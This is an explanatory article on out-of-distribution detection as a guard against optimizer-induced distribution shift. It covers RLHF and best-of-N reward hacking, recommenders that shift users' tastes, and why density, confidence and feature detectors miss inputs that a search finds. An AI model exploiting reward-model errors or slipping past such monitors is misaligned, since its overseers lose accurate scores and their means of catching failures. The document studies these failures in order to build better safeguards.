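# Detecting novel inputs and states as a guard against optimizer-induced distribution shift

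## How an optimizer carries a learned component away from its training data

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, tries to recognize inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Engineers want it because models are reliable mainly on inputs similar to their training data. A pedestrian detector trained on daytime photographs may do badly at night, usually with no sign that anything has changed. Most research deals with changes in the environment or equipment, such as bad weather or a new camera. The problem is harder when the change comes from an optimizer, meaning a search or training process that pushes toward whatever the model scores highly. AI safety researchers have proposed novelty detection as a guard in this case too. If the detector finds that the optimizer has pushed the model onto unfamiliar inputs, the system discounts the score, blocks the output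 or calls a person.

### A reward model and the policy trained against it

The standard example comes from the training of language models. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, lay out the usual workflow of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model that imitates good human-written answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these marks the developers fit a reward model, a network r that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a stand-in for human judgment. The fit assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Finally the developers train the language model, now called the policy, to maximize

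average r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement.

The reward model learned from answers that an ordinary language model generated. As the policy trains, its answers change but the reward model does not. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing such answers and receiving inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed.

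A small error in the reward model is enough to cause this. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) starts from the exact solution of the objective above, in which the optimized policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 3 points, and that all the other answers get equal scores. With β = 1, the relative weight of the flawed answers is multiplied by e³, about 20, and they make up 0.2% of the policy's output. With β = 0.3, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and they make up 69%. The reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers is only 0.0009, so it would appear excellent in a test on held-out data.

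Higuchi and colleagues call this policy-induced distribution shift, and they conclude that a small prediction error on the original distribution does not by itself guarantee that the resulting policy has high value. The reweighting formula applies to language models to the extent that training reaches the optimum, but the rates they derive may not, because their theorems assume Gaussian inputs and a reward that depends on one hidden direction. Failure is also not certain, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) as a warning rather than a theorem about every reward model.

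### Training, searching and acting

Training a policy against the reward model is one of three ways to move the reward model's inputs away from its training data. The training changes the policy's weights, so the policy can come to write answers that the starting model would almost never have written.

Best-of-N sampling can cause the same shift without any training. The system draws N answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward. Each candidate is an ordinary sample, but choosing the highest-scoring one favors answers that the reward overrates. If one answer in 1,000 is bad and badly overrated, a single sample has a 0.1% chance of being such an answer. A pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 1,000 about 63%, and the selection rule then picks it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the method suffers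 from reward hacking, a high proxy score without the quality behind it, when N is large. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says reward hacking begins when more search lowers the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favored those with over-optimistic scores.

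An agent's own actions can also lead it into new states. A robot's next camera image depends on where its last movement put it, so a policy that departs slightly from its training behavior soon receives inputs that were not in its training data. Planning makes this worse. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, and choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot can fit through a narrow gap on a shorter route, the planner picks that route because of the error, and the robot drives into a gap it can't get through.

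The possible responses to a detector's warning depend on how the optimizer is being used. During training, developers can pause and collect new human labels. A system choosing among candidates can reject the flagged one and take the next. An agent acting in the world may already be in trouble when the warning comes, such as a robot wedged in a gap.

### Shifts that nobody searched for

When a diagnostic model moves to a new hospital, the scanners differ, the patients are older, and accuracy drops. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the usual causes of such natural shift: faulty or degrading sensors, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and training samples that missed some real-world conditions. These can do great damage, but none of them depends on where the model is wrong; fog, for example, doesn't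 get thicker wherever a pedestrian detector is weakest. The shift an optimizer causes does tend to follow the model's errors, because the optimizer favors inputs that the model overestimates.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but the predictor did not cause the shift. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can cause one, because it can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

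In Krueger and colleagues' smallest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them shrinks the variance of the other on the next round, which lowers future error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't do this. They often did when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that repeatedly replaces the worst of many learners with copies of the best. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of shift into these environments, so the results don't measure how common the problem is in practice. They do show that changing the training algorithm, without changing the performance measure, can determine whether a system exploits the shift.

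Optimizer-induced shift is a slightly different idea. In the reward-model example, the policy's training changes the reward model's inputs in pursuit of higher scores, rather than the reward model changing them itself. Such a shift isn't necessarily bad. Krueger and colleagues point out that a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions, and that reinforcement learning normally encourages such changes. RLHF is also meant to produce better answers than the ones people compared, so a guard that blocked everything new would block those improvements along with the errors.

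### What a novelty detector measures

A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In a made-up example, a detector scores 1,100 answers. The reward model has badly overrated 100 of them (the "bad" ones) and judged the other 1,000 about right.

| Novelty score | Bad answers | Good answers | Recall if the alarm starts here | False positive rate if the alarm starts here |
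|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 50 | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 20 | 150 | 90% | 20% |
| Low | 10 | 800 | 100% | 100% |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. This detector has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

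That figure sounds good, but it doesn't account for how rare bad answers may be or which ones the detector misses. If only one answer in 1,000 is bad, the strictest threshold in the table yields about 70 false alarms for every real one. The missed answers matter more under optimization. Ten bad answers have low novelty scores, which is tolerable if bad answers turn up at random. But a search that maximizes reward with a penalty for novelty will be left with exactly those ten, and an AUROC computed on a fixed test set doesn't measure that effect.

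It is also not always clear which inputs count as unfamiliar. A survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), gives the textbook definition that a data point is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability under the training distribution falls below some small number, which someone has to choose. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test photographs in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious border at any step.

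Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. In semantic shift, which Guérin and colleagues call novelty, the right answer is not among those the model can give, as when a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is given a picture of a frog. The reward-model example is mostly covariate shift, since people would judge each answer as before and only the mix of answers has changed. Krueger and colleagues also discuss concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, for instance because a recommender has altered its users' tastes. A detector that checks only inputs cannot detect concept shift.

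Some detectors measure uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it, unlike the randomness of a fair die. Developers often estimate it with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The models should agree when the data determine the answer and may disagree otherwise. Ensembles of large models are expensive, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls ensembles of reward models impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain.

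### The idea in 2016

Two research agendas made this proposal early, in 2016. One of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues, called for models that often perform well on a new distribution and also detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or ask a person. It discussed a standard remedy for covariate shift, weighting each training example by how much more common it is in the new distribution, and warned that the resulting estimate has very high variance unless the two distributions are close. This is a problem in the running example, where the formula of Higuchi and colleagues makes the weights proportional to exp(r/β), so the answers the reward model scores highest get the largest weights.

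*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls a closely related problem inductive ambiguity identification. It retells a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to separate Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet photographs were taken on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, and the network had learned brightness. A better system would detect that its data fit both "tank type" and "brightness", and would request clarification when given a photograph of an American tank in sunshine. One formal version, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. It can guarantee zero critical errors if the set includes a correct hypothesis, but efficient algorithms exist only for simple families of hypotheses.

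In the same agenda, Taylor and colleagues discussed optimization under the heading of conservative concepts. If a classifier is trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and a system then makes whatever the classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver, the result may be absurdly small. The relevant negative examples are now the strange edge cases that the optimizer finds, and the training set contained few of them. They suggested that good anomaly detection would help.

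### Two assumptions

The guard works only if the component's serious errors occur on unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and point out that this set only partly overlaps with the training distribution. The guard can therefore flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly and miss errors on ordinary ones. In tests on 54 combinations of image data and network, they found that excellent OOD detection scores could give a false impression of safety. All the networks were image classifiers, and only a third of the combinations involved anything like an optimizer, namely adversarial attacks, which compute small changes to an image to make the network fail. The apology case suggests that the problem extends to reward models, since apologies are not unusual in answers and searches can find failures on inputs that look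 familiar.

The guard also needs a detector that still detects unfamiliar inputs and states while an optimizer is putting pressure on the component. Detectors are usually fitted to data themselves, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that learned safety checks may fail silently on inputs far from their training data. Without such pressure, the signal can be clear. Huang and colleagues sorted a policy's answers by hand into reward-exploiting and normal ones and compared a language model's internal activations on them. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting answers, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. But no detector was used to train that policy, so nothing had pushed it to make the two groups' activations more similar.

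## Scoring inputs by estimated probability, and why this misleads

The most direct novelty detector estimates how probable each input is and raises an alarm when the estimate is low. Christopher Bishop described this method in a 1994 paper on validating neural networks. Developers fit a density model p(x) to the component's training inputs, usually by maximizing the average of log p(x) over them. The detector then raises an alarm when log p(x) for a new input falls below a threshold. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives the example of a threshold with 95% of the distribution's probability above it, which causes a false alarm on about one ordinary input in 20.

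The method needs no labels or examples of failures, which is useful when an optimizer causes the shift, because nobody knows in advance which inputs the optimizer will find. According to *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019), researchers long thought the method unworkable for images and audio because good density models were too hard to learn. Deep generative models seemed to remove that obstacle.

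An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities together. Language models assign probabilities to text in the same way, which is why perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, can serve as a monitor of conversations. A normalizing flow such as Glow works differently. It uses an invertible network f to turn each image x into a point z = f(x), and training pushes those points toward a standard Gaussian distribution. The log density of an image then has two terms:

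log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density at z. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

### House numbers that look more familiar than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the method on images that no person would confuse. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored images from SVHN, a set of house numbers. They repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The results below are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

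| Glow's training data | Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models assigned higher density to the unrelated images than to their own training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so the gap between held-out photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. Bishop's rule would accept nearly all the house numbers. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for the same pair of datasets, which means the detector rated the photograph as more unusual in about 92% of comparisons between a photograph and a house number.

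PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, another common kind of generative model, failed in the same way, and in each case the whole distribution of scores had moved, not just its tail. The gap was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. But when Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

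Nalisnick and colleagues explained the pattern by the variance of the data and the curvature of the model. A one-dimensional case shows the idea. Take a Gaussian density model with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density peaks at 0 and curves downward on both sides. New data with mean 0 and variance 0.5 stay closer to the peak, so their average log density is 0.25 nats higher than that of the training data (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits). Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the advantage comes to 768 nats. For images, they expanded log p to second order around the mean that the two datasets roughly share, and obtained

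E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

Here p* is the training distribution, q is the new one, Σ is the covariance of each, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. If log p curves downward, the dataset with less variance gets the higher density. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase, because its average pixel values are nearly the same as those of CIFAR-10's photographs and its variance is lower in all three color channels.

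The expansion is crude, and the derivation covers only a simplified Glow in which f changes volumes by the same factor everywhere. But that version also fails on house numbers. In a direct test of the explanation, moving pixel values toward middle gray, which shrinks their variance, raised the density of both datasets, as predicted. Images of a single flat color had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

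### High density in places where samples never fall

A flat gray square can have the highest density of any image even if the model would essentially never generate one. The standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how. Its log density at a point x is

log p(x) = −500 · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

which is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the distance comes out near √1,000, or 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The log density there is 1,000/2 = 500 nats lower than at the origin. And yet the chance that a sample lands within even half the usual distance of the origin is below 10⁻¹³⁸. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is almost no volume near the origin. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, which overwhelms the falling density until r reaches about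 31.6.

That shell is the Gaussian's typical set. In general, the typical set contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that house numbers, like the origin, have high density but lie outside the typical set. They noted that an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, yet nobody had seen the model generate one.

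One fix is to raise an alarm when log p(x) is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of M inputs and measures how far that average is from the training set's average. To set the threshold, it repeats this measurement on random batches of held-out data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 batches.

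It did much worse when the new images were closer to the training images. With Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, it flagged 2% of pairs of images from CIFAR-10 and 74% of batches of 25. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in more categories. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the log densities of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

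The test needs batches, which also limits where a guard could use it. During reinforcement learning, a policy generates many answers at each step, so a batch is available. A system that must accept or reject one answer, or a robot about to make one movement, has only one sample to test.

### Dividing by a background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different fix, which compares two density models. The work was motivated by a medical problem. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will be given DNA from species that were undiscovered when it was trained, and it should not assign them to a known class. Ren and colleagues treated 10 classes discovered before 2011 as familiar and 60 discovered after 2016 as new, and trained a model to predict each letter of a 250-letter fragment from the letters before it.

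The model's log density separated new from familiar fragments with an AUROC of only 0.626. One reason was that the log density depended strongly on GC-content, the share of a fragment's letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. A fragment from an unknown species could therefore score well by having the right GC-content, even if it had none of the patterns characteristic of the known species.

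To remove this effect, they trained a second, background model on corrupted copies of the same data, in which they had replaced random letters, typically 10% to 20% of them. The corruption destroys the specific patterns but leaves overall statistics such as GC-content mostly in place. The new score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. Whatever both models have learned about the background cancels. The AUROC rose to 0.755, higher than any of the alternatives they tried, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 0.695. It is still not a good detector. At 80% recall its false positive rate was 47%. On images the gain was far larger: for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC went from 0.095 to about 0.93.

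Serrà and colleagues got a background model with little extra work by using ordinary file compression. They had noticed that density rises as images get simpler. In one experiment, they merged neighboring pixels of random noise into larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color, and density rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its log density under models trained on CIFAR-10 was −0.9 or stronger. So they subtracted the compressed size from the model's negative log density, both in bits per dimension. This is again a ratio of two densities, on a log scale, because a compressor that uses L bits to encode an input implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ.

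The table gives their AUROCs for single images under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. "File size alone" does not use Glow and treats images with large compressed files as novel. "Two-sided" flags images whose log density is far from the training average in either direction, which applies the typicality idea to one image at a time.

| New images | Log density | File size alone | Two-sided | Corrected for complexity |
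|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single flat colors | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On house numbers, a trained generative model did about as well as checking the file size, and both did very badly. The table also shows that reversing the detector wouldn't fix it, because a reversed detector would miss the noise.

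The correction improves every weak result here, but its success depends on details that a developer would have trouble choosing in advance. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with a compressor called FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. With a PixelCNN-type model in place of Glow, the CIFAR-100 result was 0.535, barely better than guessing. (CIFAR-100 shares some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so it is not entirely new.)

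Ren and colleagues tuned the corruption rate on examples of novel inputs, using bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA model and grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the image model. They report that simulated examples also work. To choose such examples, a developer guarding against an optimizer would have to guess what the inputs the optimizer will find look like.

Another proposed repair, WAIC, has replicated poorly. It scores an input by taking the average log density across an ensemble of density models and subtracting the variance among the models. Its inventors reported an AUROC of 0.766 for telling digits from clothing and 1.000 for detecting house numbers. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 on the digits, and Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that they could not replicate the original performance.

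Of these repairs, ratios have the best record and the best theoretical support. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a patch for a broken one. If the developer knows exactly which distribution q the new inputs come from, no test can beat a threshold on p(x)/q(x), by a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson.

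For a given prompt, that theorem implies that the best possible test of whether an answer came from a fully optimized policy is a threshold on the reward. This follows from the reweighting formula of Higuchi and colleagues, which makes the log ratio between the starting model and the optimized policy a constant minus r/β. The test flags high-scoring answers, but it can't tell the ones that deserve their scores from the ones that don't.

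### Would a perfect density model work?

The repairs do not explain why scoring by density fails. Le Lan and Dinh argue that better density models would not fix Bishop's rule, because the rule can fail even when the model matches the data exactly.

Probability density depends on the coordinates used to measure volume. Suppose a robot's distance from a wall is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 meters. In meters, every distance has the same density. If the sensor instead reports 1 divided by the distance, the density at distance x is proportional to x², so a position 1 meter from the wall has 1/100 the density of one 10 meters away. Both readings carry the same information, but a low-density alarm would flag the closest positions first if it used the reciprocal, and would treat them like any other position if it used meters.

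An invertible change of coordinates f divides the density at x by |det ∂f/∂x|. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible f that changes only one coordinate and gives each input x the density s(x). If s is constant, every input has the same density, and neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can single out any of them. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, doesn't determine which points are outliers.

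They also built an example with pixels. Most are nearly black and a few are white, and a viewer would call the white ones anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colors whose volume is a thousand times that of the white pixels' range, so black and white have equal density. Given the true density, Bishop's rule flags neither black nor white, but does flag one particular dark gray.

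An optimizer can't exploit the choice of coordinates by itself, since developers make that choice. But the choice makes the density ranking partly arbitrary before any search begins. Density ratios avoid this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, however, using a ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

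Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models. They find it reasonable to assume that an image of a house number has zero probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, since nobody would expect to draw one even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would give it a density of zero, which would stay below any positive density under every change of coordinates. On this view, real models fail because they assign a little probability to images that should have none.

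A model needs to misplace very little probability to score impossible images as highly as real ones. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 impossible ones. A model that moves 1% of its probability onto the impossible images gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than each real image now has. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data drops by only 0.01 nats. If there are only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% has the same effect, and the drop is 0.0001 nats. As with the flawed reward model in the previous section, the error barely shows up in a test on ordinary data.

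Zhang and colleagues also think typicality is the wrong diagnosis. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, the single most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one sequence that has 75% heads with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. So the fact that the typical set is small and has nearly all the probability is no reason to call all heads abnormal. Zhang and colleagues accept that the two-sided test often works, but they think it works by correcting for a known error of the models, which give some foreign images too much density.

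The two camps disagree about an assumption that neither can check. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the data distribution has some density everywhere, and reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise added to either dataset would make the two overlap. Zhang and colleagues assume no overlap and admit that this is untestable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, supply a formula that helps to place both views. If new inputs come from a distribution Q, the model's average log density on them is

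−KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

where P_θ is the model and H(Q) is the entropy of the new data. The KL term punishes unfamiliar data, as one would want. The entropy term favors simple data however unfamiliar they are, and if the distributions overlap it can win even when the model is perfect. In a ratio, the entropy term cancels. But if the distributions don't overlap and the model is perfect, the KL term is infinite and house numbers should score minus infinity. No experiment has shown that, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem.

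Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also conjecture that the misleading scores are linked to the geometry of the data. Natural images may occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values, in which case a density over the whole space is the wrong thing to estimate. Models confined to such a surface have correctly given handwritten digits a lower density than clothing.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows learn correlations between neighboring pixels and general-purpose ways of encoding images, rather than what is specific to their dataset. In images of house numbers, neighboring pixels predict each other very well. Zhang and colleagues add that training can lower the density of chosen images from outside the dataset while keeping the density of ordinary images high. So good solutions exist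 within current model families, but the usual training doesn't find them. This failure is also hard to detect. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that nobody knows the entropy of the true data, so nobody can check whether the remaining KL divergence is near zero.

This makes estimation error a convincing explanation for the models people have tested, though perhaps not the only one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) is more cautious about attributing the failure to the models. Its test uses a fitted model to turn ordinary images into something like white noise, and flags any image whose output doesn't resemble white noise. The test worked well on the usual pairs of datasets, so a failure of the plain density score is not conclusive evidence of a bad model.

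Both papers conclude that a detector needs some assumption about what it is meant to detect, so someone building a guard needs such an assumption whichever paper is right. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the developer would need accurate densities in regions where there are no data to check them, while on Le Lan and Dinh's account even accurate densities would not be enough.

### What a search could do to a density score

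These experiments used ready-made datasets and synthetic images. None of them ran an optimizer against a density score, so what follows is an inference.

A system might pick the input that maximizes r(x) + λ · log p(x), where the second term is meant to keep the search near the training data. Under the CIFAR-10 model, replacing an average held-out photograph with a flat square of color raises log₂ p(x) by about 8,800 bits. The term meant to penalize novelty therefore mostly rewards blandness, and the search may drift toward simple, repetitive inputs. If the reward model overrates some of those inputs, the term makes the problem worse by steering the search toward them. A hard threshold on log p(x) wouldn't steer the search toward such inputs, but it wouldn't exclude them either. Text may not be safer, since Le Lan and Dinh note that the most probable outputs are atypical in discrete spaces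 too. The KL penalty in RLHF avoids this particular problem because it also rewards the policy for varied answers.

A two-sided test blocks the flat squares but still accepts many other abnormal inputs that the search could find. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the test checks only whether a point lies about 31.6 from the origin. A point with 31.6 in one coordinate and zero in the other 999 passes, although that coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

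Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any detector that scores each input with a single number, there are other distributions it can't distinguish from the ordinary one better than by guessing, even if it has access to the true distribution of ordinary inputs. Their example takes points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian and moves each one onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the center. The log densities of the moved points under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before. Averaging over a batch doesn't help, because the averages match too. A policy that had collapsed in a similar way, for example onto answers that all contain an apology, could pass such a test on every answer.

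## Scoring inputs by a model's features or confidence

Estimating density takes a second model alongside the one that developers want to guard. A cheaper family of detectors reuses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. Researchers have developed these detectors mostly on image classifiers. A classifier first turns an image into a feature vector h, the few hundred or few thousand numbers in its next-to-last layer. From h it computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

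p(k) = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j)

### Three detectors

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The reasoning is that a classifier will often split its probability among several classes when an image fits none of them. They warned that the highest probability, taken alone, is a misleading measure of confidence. It is more useful for ranking images than for estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

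Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image with logits 10, 2 and 1 and an image with logits 4, −4 and −5 both get a maximum probability of 0.9995, although the classifier responded much more strongly to one of them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(f_k / T)

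With the temperature T set to 1, the two images have energies of about −10 and −4, and the detector flags images with high energy. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two partly cancels the difference between familiar and novel images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

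Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. Average recall was 49% with softmax scores and 67% with energy scores. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell slightly on the house-number dataset. They also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but the usual training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing its softmax probabilities.

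The third detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the features. It computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

As a made-up example, suppose a network has only two features. For cats, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared distance from a feature vector (a, b) to the cat mean is then (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

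| Feature vector | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of cats farther out, if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1 in 77,000 |

The detector flags the vector (1.5, −1.5) because one feature is high while the other is low, which almost never happens with cats. It flags the vector even though neither feature is unusual by itself and the vector is closer to the average in straight-line distance.

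The Mahalanobis distance is still a density score, because half the squared distance is, up to a constant, the negative log density of a Gaussian. But the density is over features, which ought to reflect what is in the image better than raw pixels do. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) compared the detectors on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.79 for softmax, 0.83 for energy and 0.62 for Mahalanobis distance, which did worse than chance on photographs of plants and animals. They suspected that the Gaussian fit breaks down with so many classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that later work resolved much of the problem by normalizing the features first.

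### Far features and unclear labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature-based and confidence-based methods rely on the wrong signal. If so, better scoring formulas may not help much. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Confidence-based methods, such as softmax and energy, measure how unsure the model is about which known label applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane. If an airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

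Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

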